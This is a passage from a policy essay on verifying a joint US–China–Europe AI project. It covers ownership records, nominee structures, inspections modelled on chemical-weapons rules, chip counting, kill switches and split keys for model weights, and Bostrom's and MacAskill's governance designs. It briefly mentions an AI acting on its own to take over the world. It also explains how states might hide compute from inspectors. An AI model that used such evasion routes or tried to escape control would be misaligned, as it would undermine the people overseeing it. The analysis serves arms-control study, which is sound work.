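All four have to be true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a system of checks is only as robust as its weakest part. Excellent evidence about a lab's shareholders would do little to reassure a partner if the lab's researchers were working somewhere else.

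### Who produces the evidence?

Officials would write the list of labs, probably from what companies told them. The partner could check this list against research papers, job advertisements and chip sales. But a lab can grow inside an organisation that nobody thinks of as an AI developer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a way to evade inspectors. DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2022. A list of Chinese AI labs from that year would probably have left the fund out.

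Most of the evidence that the partner had received the real lab would come from the lab itself. Harack and colleagues distinguish between whether the knowledge a lab shares is authentic and whether it is complete. The partner can test authenticity directly by comparing the model it receives with the one the lab sells, or by training a small model with the lab's methods to see whether they work. Completeness is harder to test, because a lab could hand over methods that work and keep back better ones.

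The partner could check payroll records and the names on research papers to see whether the right people had come. Inspectors could also interview staff, but Harack and colleagues think this works poorly when the stakes are high, because a government can keep witnesses away or employ only people it trusts. A joint lab has one advantage over an ordinary treaty, because the partner's own engineers would work there every day and would probably notice within months if a famous researcher couldn't explain his own code.

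A government hiding a lab would be very unlikely to report it, so evidence of a parallel programme would have to come mainly from the partner's satellites and spies, chipmakers' sales records, and insiders willing to talk.

The former owner and the lab would give inspectors the share register, board minutes, and lists of people who can sign contracts or hire staff, to show who controls the lab. But Arm China's dismissed chief executive kept control of the company for almost two years because he had its seal. In an AI lab, the equivalent of the seal might be an administrator's password, so inspectors would need to check who can access the models as well as who owns the shares.

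A private sale leaves better evidence than a transfer between state bodies. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, would sue if they weren't paid. If a ministry recorded a state-owned lab as transferred to the project, nobody outside the government would have the same reason to check that the transfer was real.

Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as already highly verifiable. International institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. But this information covers only the project itself. If the project is meant to be the only one of its kind, as with MAGIC, its members also need to ban rivals and check what computers elsewhere are doing. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet do this checking.

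### What records does each kind of owner leave?

| Evidence | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Audited and detailed for listed companies; little public for others | Audited for listed companies; short annual reports for others | Company registers; audited accounts for public bodies |
| Names of owners | Holders of more than 5% of a listed company | Registered shareholders of most companies | Often registered shareholders; limited public access to the people behind them |
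| State spending | Public budgets and contracts, except classified ones | Official budgets and tenders, with little on military work | EU and national budgets and tenders, except much defence work |
| Independent checks | Courts, press and whistleblowers | Few, since the Party oversees courts and press | Courts, press and public auditors |

American securities law would help a partner a lot. Anthropic now has to publish audited accounts and report major events, usually within four business days, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. But if a joint project bought the whole company, its shares would stop trading publicly and the filings would end when the partner started to need them, unless the founding agreement required them to continue.

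It can be hard to find out who owns an unlisted American company. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from a new requirement to tell it who their real owners are.

The US securities regulator also rewards whistleblowers, who can receive 10–30% of the resulting penalties. Wasil and colleagues cite the case of three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million, and the three shared $83 million. A similar scheme could reward an engineer who reported a hidden computing cluster. But a government would probably classify a parallel lab, and an employee who revealed it would then risk prosecution.

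China's company register revealed DeepSeek's 31 second-round investors. But the state runs the register, and in 2023 several Chinese data companies restricted foreigners' access to corporate records. That March, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised counter-espionage law took effect in July and extended to documents and data that concern "national security and interests", which it does not define. Without an explicit exemption, a person who helped a foreign partner trace a lab's owners might be committing a crime.

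Beijing has yielded to foreign demands for inspection before. For more than a decade it kept the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from fully inspecting the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, those companies faced removal from American exchanges. In autumn 2022 American inspectors reviewed complete audit files in Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits. Washington could offer continued access to its stock market in return, and the inspectors already knew which firms to visit.

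Europe's public compute is the easiest to check. A partner could confirm much of JUPITER's cost and equipment from tender notices and EuroHPC's accounts, without a site visit. Mistral publishes much less. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice also struck down, on privacy grounds, a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners.

#### Nominees and layered partnerships

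A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately controls a company or enjoys its profits, whatever name is on the register. Suppose a founder sells his lab to the joint project but wants to keep its best team for himself:

1. The team resigns and joins a small new company.

2. A partnership owns all of this company. Outside investors supply 99% of its money, and the general partner, which runs it, supplies the other 1%.

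3. The register names the founder's old classmate as the general partner's owner. A private contract obliges the classmate to follow the founder's instructions and pass on the profits. The classmate is a nominee.

The founder would control the company, even though an inspector who added up shareholdings would find that the founder owned nothing and the classmate had an indirect interest of 1%. Liang's partnerships at DeepSeek have the same legal form, but the register lists him as the owner of their manager.

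When a nominee holds shares for a hidden owner, Chinese courts generally enforce the contract between the two, which makes the arrangement safer for the owner. Since November 2024 most Chinese companies have had to report their beneficial owners, but the public cannot search the database. Inspectors would do better to ask who lends the company money, who supplies its chips and where its staff worked before.

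### How do chemical-weapons inspectors reach private plants?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers state-owned and private factories alike. It works through national governments:

1. Each member state passes laws that bind the companies on its territory, and sets up a national authority.

2. Companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts report to that authority.

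3. The state declares the plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

4. The OPCW chooses plants and sends inspectors. They tour the site, agree on a detailed plan, examine the equipment and go through the records. Plants that handle more dangerous chemicals get stricter inspections.

Before the pandemic, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out 241 industrial inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible sites. An AI treaty could use the same kind of inspections to cover OpenAI, DeepSeek and JUPITER, because each government would be responsible for the sites on its territory, whoever owned them.

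A member state can also request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not. The host may limit what the inspectors see, and can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A chemical plant may still have traces of a banned substance after that delay, but an AI lab could delete a model and its logs in an afternoon. The lab would struggle to move 50,000 chips, though.

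No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a state may keep quiet about a violation it learned of from a spy, in order to protect the spy. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma.

Syria shows how incomplete a declaration can be. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of the weapons Syria had declared. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that the country had more than 100 chemical-weapons sites, far more than Assad had declared.

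#### Searching private premises in the United States

The Fourth Amendment protects American companies from unreasonable searches, so the United States had to adapt its inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Officials first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they need an administrative warrant, which requires a reasonable plan for choosing sites but no evidence of a crime. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. The 1998 law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

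Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for AI labs. An American owner could then delay inspectors in court. A Chinese founder could do much less to resist inspections that Beijing supported, and could hardly allow them if Beijing objected.

### What can random inspections find?

Suppose a country declares 40 computing sites, and its declarations for 2 of them are false. One might be training a frontier model in what it calls an ordinary cloud data centre. Inspectors visit 27 of the 40, chosen at random. They miss both false declarations only if both sites are among the 13 they don't visit:

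(13 × 12) ÷ (40 × 39) = 0.1

They therefore have a 90% chance of visiting at least one of the two sites with false declarations. If they recognise a false declaration on only 80% of visits to such sites, their chance of finding one falls to about 79%. If only one declaration is false, they need 36 visits for a 90% chance of reaching that site.

Now suppose all 40 declarations are true, but the secret training takes place in an undeclared 41st building. Inspectors would not find it even if they visited all 40 declared sites, because they choose from a list that the other government wrote.

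#### Counting chips

To find a building missing from the list, the partner needs information from other sources. Chip sales records are perhaps the best. If manufacturers' records show that a country received a million AI chips, and inspectors count 950,000 of them at declared sites, hidden sites can contain at most 50,000 of them, which limits the possible size of a secret programme.

The method depends on an accurate count of all chips. It would miss smuggled chips, and for chips made in China, Beijing would have to open the factories' records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

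Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, because so much cooling equipment stands out beside a fairly small building. One automated classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

These results are for data centres that nobody was hiding. If a government actively concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. (Some writers have suggested putting data centres under the sea. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, notes that it is unclear whether this would work at the scale that frontier training needs.)

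Under the same assumptions as for JUPITER, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days, and one with 10,000 could do it in about two months. Frontier models now need far more computing power, so a secret lab that started from nothing would probably fall behind. But a member of the joint project would already have a copy of its best model and could secretly improve it, so pooling would reduce the computing power that a parallel programme needs.

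A partner may find a hidden site more easily through the people who worked on it than through its heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, recommends interviewing the many people who build and run data centres, including hardware sellers and air-conditioning technicians. They would be easier to reach than a lab's researchers, and a government would find it harder to vet them all.

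#### Checking what a declared site is doing

Inspectors in a data centre can count its chips but can't see what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues propose having equipment in the data centre record a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes what data and software the machines used without revealing them. The owner would later supply the data and software to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would confirm that they matched the code, test whether the work broke the rules, and report only the result.

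Some recent chips already have part of the necessary technology. Harack and colleagues think a full system is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. The system would check only machines connected to it, so the partner would still have to look for hidden ones.

### Is David Sacks right that nobody can check China?

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News in September 2026 that the United States could not verify Chinese commitments on AI the way it had verified Soviet commitments on nuclear weapons. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was arguing against an AI slowdown, but a merger would need many of the same checks on labs that stayed outside it.

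Choussat and Khoja (2026) had argued the opposite a month earlier in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They propose putting American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's frontier labs, who could read internal messages, code and logs, question staff, and examine the hardware. Most of this needs no new technology, since AI companies already record much of what their employees and computers do. They also propose looking for labs outside the arrangement by auditing chipmakers and comparing chip sales with the declared sites.

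Sceptics of a slowdown argue that countries would refuse any checks that could leak trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that governments can steal those secrets fairly easily anyway. That reply is unlikely to persuade an owner, because a company that fears theft still has reason to keep a rival's officials out of its code, and its shareholders could demand compensation.

The Soviet comparison partly supports Sacks. Nuclear arms agreements before 1987 relied on each side's own satellites and intelligence, which can be used to count missile silos but not to find out what a data centre is training. But Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors later visited each other's bases and counted warheads. Both governments had agreed to let them in, so whether "we can't verify" is true depends partly on what Washington and Beijing will allow.

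Inspectors could establish that DeepSeek's known staff, models and machines had joined a project, so Sacks is wrong if he means that a partner could verify nothing. He has a stronger case about hidden programmes, because even optimists about verification think it could only limit their size. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a different objection, saying the United States couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress reported. He was predicting what Beijing would choose, and verification would matter only if that prediction proved wrong.

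### Is an open society easier to check?

An open society is easier to check mainly because its silence is more informative. Suppose a partner thinks there is a 20% chance that each country has a secret lab. It also thinks such a lab would leak within a year with a probability of 70% in the United States and 20% in China. (All three numbers are invented.) If a year passes without a leak, the chance that a secret lab exists becomes:

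United States: (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

China: (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 17%

The quiet year is quite reassuring about the United States and tells the partner little about China.

Beijing might not accept the 70%, because private American companies can also work in secret. Lockheed, a private company, built the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981, but the Pentagon didn't acknowledge it until 1988. The US is most open about listed companies and much less open about classified work, where a parallel programme would most likely be.

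Washington would also probably learn more than Beijing from 27 inspections in each country, because the United States is more open and Beijing can already read Anthropic's filings and American newspapers. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1955, when Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as spying. A Chinese negotiator could ask for something extra in return for the same number of visits, such as access to classified American computing sites.

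## What arrangements could make up for the difference in ownership?

No arrangement proposed so far fully makes up for the difference in ownership. The most equal ones compare payments, staff and computing time instead of companies, but they leave out the labs. Others include the labs, but without equal votes or without pooling.

Governments could take matching stakes in their labs before negotiating, or each could name one organisation to hold its share of a project. They could pool staff and computers and leave the companies alone. The philosopher William MacAskill would weight votes by investment, in a plan set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). And Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let countries buy shares in a lab instead of merging labs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence,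 here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.)

| Design | Contribution | Votes | Benefits | Duties | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching state stakes | No: 5% of Anthropic is worth almost 13 times 5% of DeepSeek | Partly: golden shares can carry the same veto | Left to a later treaty | Partly: each government can stop a sale but not order one | Left to a later treaty |
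| A named holder for each party | Yes, if each pays the same | Yes, if the treaty fixes equal shares | Yes | Yes: each state answers for its holder | Yes: a state replaces its holder or leaves |
| Pooled staff and computers | Yes, but only at the level of the weakest party | Yes | Yes: each takes a copy of the model | Partly: labs outside stay free | Mostly: staff and machines go home, but shared knowledge stays shared |
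| Intelsat for AGI | No: the US invests most | No: the US has 52% | No: profits follow investment | Partly: one training limit for all, in a project the US largely controls | No rule |
| Open global investment | Everyone pays the same price per share | No: some shares carry far more votes | Partly: profits, but no right to the models | No: the host country regulates the company | Yes: an investor can sell |

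### Matching the owners first

The American and Chinese governments could each acquire the same kind of stake in their countries' labs and then negotiate as owners with similar powers. France and Germany settled on a similar plan for the defence company KNDS.

OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the US government could be a first step on the American side. *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company* (Outlook Business, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggested every leading American developer put 5% of its shares into one fund, modelled on Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own closer to half of each company. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google and Meta would agree even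 to 5%.

The Chinese state already holds about 5% of DeepSeek, so the two stakes could match in percentage quite soon, though not in value. Neither would let a government commit the company to anything.

Golden shares would suit this purpose better, because the rights they carry don't depend on the size of the stake. Each government could hold one share in each of its labs, with the right to appoint a director and to veto any transfer of models. Once a lab had joined the project, its government could stop it from leaving. The design's main weakness is that a veto can't make a lab join, so Anthropic's founders could still vote against joining.

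The law might also limit these arrangements. The US government bought its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, a law on subsidies for chipmakers, and a similar stake in AI companies would probably need a new Act of Congress, according to Mint's *OpenAI mulls 5% US government stake to share AI wealth with Americans*. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several national golden shares for restricting the free movement of capital, although it accepts some that protect public security.

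### One named holder for each party

A joint AI project could adopt Inmarsat's rule that each state names one organisation, public or private, to hold its share. The United States might name a new company owned by several labs and cloud suppliers. China might name a state investment company, and Europe an agency like Fusion for Energy.

If the project cost $60 billion a year, each of the three holders would owe $20 billion and cast a third of the votes. Whether the $20 billion came from shareholders or taxpayers would be a domestic matter, so nobody would have to compare Anthropic's value with DeepSeek's.

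This would meet all five tests in principle. (Inmarsat's other rule, that shares are set by use, would undo the equality if American customers used the models most.) But each holder would contribute money, not a lab. Inmarsat could order satellites from manufacturers, while a joint AI project would still have to hire researchers and obtain the methods they use. The American holder would also want a return on $20 billion a year, which could be hard to earn if the project held back models it considered dangerous.

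The US government would need a holder that followed its instructions. Congress could create one, as it did with Comsat, but the new company would start without any of the existing labs' staff or models.

### Pooling assets and leaving the companies alone

The parties could also set up a new research body. Labs would lend it engineers for a fixed period while continuing to employ them, and governments or cloud companies would supply computing time. The new body would own the models it trained, and no shareholder would have to sell anything.

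Contributions of this kind are easier to compare than companies, because computing time has a market price and a year of an engineer's work has a salary. But equal contributions can be no larger than the weakest party can manage. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, can supply about 210 million GPU hours in a year if nobody else uses it. If the United States, China and Europe each supplied that much, the body would have the equivalent of:

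3 × 24,000 = 72,000 H100s

That is about a third of what xAI had at one site in mid-2025. Goldstein and Salib want the joint lab to be the best in the world. For that, somebody would have to contribute much more, and would probably ask for more votes in return.

Labs that kept their owners would still have reasons to withhold technology, as foreign carmakers did when they sent outdated kits to China. Bostrom has a similar doubt about a "CERN for AGI", a research centre that governments would run jointly. Competing companies and national projects would still exist, and he doubts that any feasible version of the centre would be large enough to gain a commanding lead. It would need a lot of public money and might be slow. He also thinks it would struggle to prevent theft because its staff would come from all over the world, though that matters less if their countries are supposed to receive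 the models anyway.

Seconding staff has also become harder. Chinese rules in force since 1 June 2026 cover sending technical experts abroad and forbid companies to pass on restricted technology through training or cross-border staffing, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). In October two Chinese ministries published a draft export-control list of 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of large models trained on sensitive national data and might restrict those with more than 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026).

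Washington has restricted who may use AI models, as well as exports. Its order on Mythos and Fable required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. A similar order could cut off a Chinese engineer on loan to a joint body from her own project's model. Both governments could write exceptions for a project they had founded, but officials would have to apply them to every engineer and every new model.

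### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill would give up equality to get the United States to join. His model is the early Intelsat, in which countries' votes depended on their investment. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips.

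Forethought, the research organisation that published the plan, calls it closer to work in progress than its usual publications, and MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He divides the equity like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

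A country is in good standing if it hasn't attacked members or used more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's permission. That limit is about fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Half of the 10% is split equally among countries in good standing and half is split by population, so China would get roughly 1% without investing anything. Countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade with the members.

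The plan largely avoids the problem of private ownership, because companies would keep their shareholders and work as contractors. The project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. To attract them, it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Labs that didn't win the contract would lose the right to train the largest models, and they might well sue.

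#### Who would win a vote?

The United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or choosing the contractor, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The founders together hold:

52 + 15 = 67%

This is just over two-thirds. China could join by buying shares, but MacAskill doesn't make it a founder because he assumes the US would refuse. Even if China bought all 23% on sale, the founders could outvote it on everything. China would be giving up independent frontier training for a minority vote, and it probably wouldn't agree unless the alternative was much worse.

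The limits on American power also depend on a detail. Companies that buy shares get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the American share would be:

52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5%

The United States would then have a two-thirds majority by itself. The rule about six founders would still restrain it, but the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that rule out. MacAskill does write that the United States "gets 52% of votes", so he may intend to count every share. Negotiators would need to state in the treaty that every share counts.

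He argues that the arrangement is feasible only with an American majority, since the United States would otherwise probably dominate AI without any partners. The other founders would have some leverage, because they could threaten to withhold chips or lithography machines. That is a reasonable argument for allies, though it offers China very little.

MacAskill has also become less sure that an international project is desirable. He explains in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the plan, that he now thinks it more likely both that AI research done by AI will speed up progress only modestly and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems safe.

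#### Kill switches and split keys

Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States. Once they had produced AGI, the US government might take them over. MacAskill proposes two protections against a host country that does this.

The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Bostrom describes a version that works without anybody having to send an order:

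1. Each of several countries holds a cryptographic key, which lets it sign messages that nobody else can forge.

2. Each country regularly sends a signed message to the data centres.

3. The machines keep running as long as enough messages arrive.

4. If too many countries stay silent, the machines stop.

With nine countries, the designers could require messages from at least four to keep the data centres running. Any six countries could then shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not. The host would gain nothing by blocking the messages, because the data centres would stop without them.

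MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches. A milder version, suggested to him by Lukas Finnveden, would let each founder destroy its own fraction of the chips if others broke the agreement. But if the fractions matched the founders' equity, the eight other founders could together destroy only about 22% of the chips, and the United States would keep the rest.

The second protection covers the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The project would encrypt them and give each founder part of the key, so that only six founders together could unlock them. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. A small example needs any two of three countries:

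1. The secret key is the number 7. The designers choose a line that starts at 7 and rises by 3 at each step: y = 7 + 3x.

2. They give each country one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16).

3. The first two countries compare their points and see that the line rises by 3 for each step. One step back from 10 is 7, so they have the key.

4. A country on its own has one point. Lines with any starting number could pass through it, so it has learned nothing about the key.

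To require six of nine countries to take part, the designers would use a curve that takes six points to identify. Real systems also use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

Split keys protect a model in storage, but the project has to unlock the model on some machine to use it, and a host that controls that machine could try to copy it. A kill switch couldn't erase that copy. Both protections would therefore need hardware that the host's engineers couldn't open or alter, and the other countries would have to inspect that hardware before training began.

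### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a model in which ordinary companies develop AI and people around the world can own shares in them. In his fullest example, a listed American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Anyone may buy its shares, including rival governments, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The American government regulates the company but promises not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it more for comparison than out of conviction.

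Twenty per cent of the shares could carry much less than 20% of the votes. In his illustration, Class A shares have 1 vote, Class B shares 10 and Class C shares 1,000. Suppose AGI Corp has 1,000 shares, of which its founders hold 10 in Class C and everyone else holds Class A. If China bought 200 of the Class A shares, it would get 20% of the profits and:

200 ÷ (990 + 10,000) ≈ 1.8% of the votes

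Bostrom would offer Class B shares only to countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If China accepted it and held 200 Class B shares instead, its share of the votes would rise to about 16%. Countries would then gain votes by cooperating, but the company's home country would probably have the most influence over the framework.

#### Intelsat or a company?

Bostrom prefers his model to an Intelsat for AGI for several reasons. Governments and investors already understand company law, whereas a treaty would be untested and take longer to agree. The existing labs would rather stay independent than do contract work, and private investors could supply money that many governments don't have. He also thinks private owners would help protect the project from the American government, because politicians and rich people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. Multinational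 companies in countries with weak courts sometimes bring in prominent local families as investors for similar protection.

He accepts that Intelsat has advantages for other countries. An organisation of governments may look more legitimate than a foreign company, and AGI Corp would pay most of its taxes to the United States.

MacAskill thinks an international project is more likely than regulated companies to become the only developer of AGI, which would give it time to slow down and deal with dangers. Bostrom replies that governments could also give one company a monopoly by refusing licences to the others. Either approach would work only if countries closed their own labs. Bostrom concedes that China might be more willing to do so for an intergovernmental project than for an American company. He thinks both are unlikely at present, and says that owning shares would not make rivals abandon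 their own projects today.

#### Readers' objections

In a discussion of *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and investors who had made the world more dangerous. Dai had himself turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic. Bostrom answered that it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who had followed the existing rules, but that governments could still add higher tax bands as long as the rates stayed well below 100%.

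Another reader wrote that after Donald Trump no foreign government could believe an American guarantee. Bostrom called this an overstatement and pointed out that international investors still buy plenty of American assets. His reply works for a pension fund that wants dividends, but a Chinese state fund would worry about whether Washington would freeze its shares in a crisis, and demand for Treasury bonds is little evidence either way.

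A third reader complained that nothing in the model prevents a company, or an AI acting on its own, from trying to take over the world. Bostrom replied that every model of AGI development has the problem of an AI acting on its own. He added that under his model both the company and its government can stop a dangerous system, while in a government project only the government can. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that governments could address the problem by halting development before superintelligence.

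Bostrom describes his model as geographically neutral, which one reader called misleading. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, notes that China limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over its companies. Bostrom replies that missing laws make his model less likely to happen but not less desirable. That is a significant concession for a deal between rivals, because China would be buying into an American company without offering anything similar in return.

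#### Could the two countries buy each other's shares?

In late 2026, a Chinese fund could not count on being allowed to buy a 20% stake in Anthropic, which would cost about $220 billion. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can recommend that the president block such a purchase. It can also approve the purchase on conditions, such as a cap on the stake or limits on the buyer's votes and access to information. In 2025, CFIUS attached conditions to 25 of the 207 deals it reviewed in full, and the president ordered two foreign buyers to give up American businesses, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*. Beijing can now also review overseas investments for national security, though it would presumably clear a purchase it had ordered.

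American purchases in China face barriers on both sides. Beijing already requires Moonshot and StepFun to get approval before taking American money, to keep American investors from gaining stakes in sensitive technology, according to Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Since January 2025, the US government has banned some American investments in Chinese AI, required notice of others and left the rest alone, depending on the developer's computing power and the system's purpose. In October the Treasury proposed a stricter rule that would ban covered investments in any Chinese company that develops AI, whatever its capability or use, according to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026). Investors who broke the ban could be fined up to twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could make them sell, according to National Law Review's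 *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The US Treasury's COINS Act proposal keeps an exception for publicly traded shares, so an American fund could go on buying Zhipu or MiniMax in Hong Kong, but not a private stake in DeepSeek or a seat on its board. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) predicts that the ban would most affect private investments and those with governance rights. Americans could then share in a Chinese lab's profits but would have little say in what it does.

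Both governments could make exceptions to allow cross-ownership, but the direction of policy suggests that they don't want it badly enough. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the proposal as a sign that technological rivalry will set hard limits on Trump's deal-making with China. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December, and the law calls for final rules by 13 March 2027.
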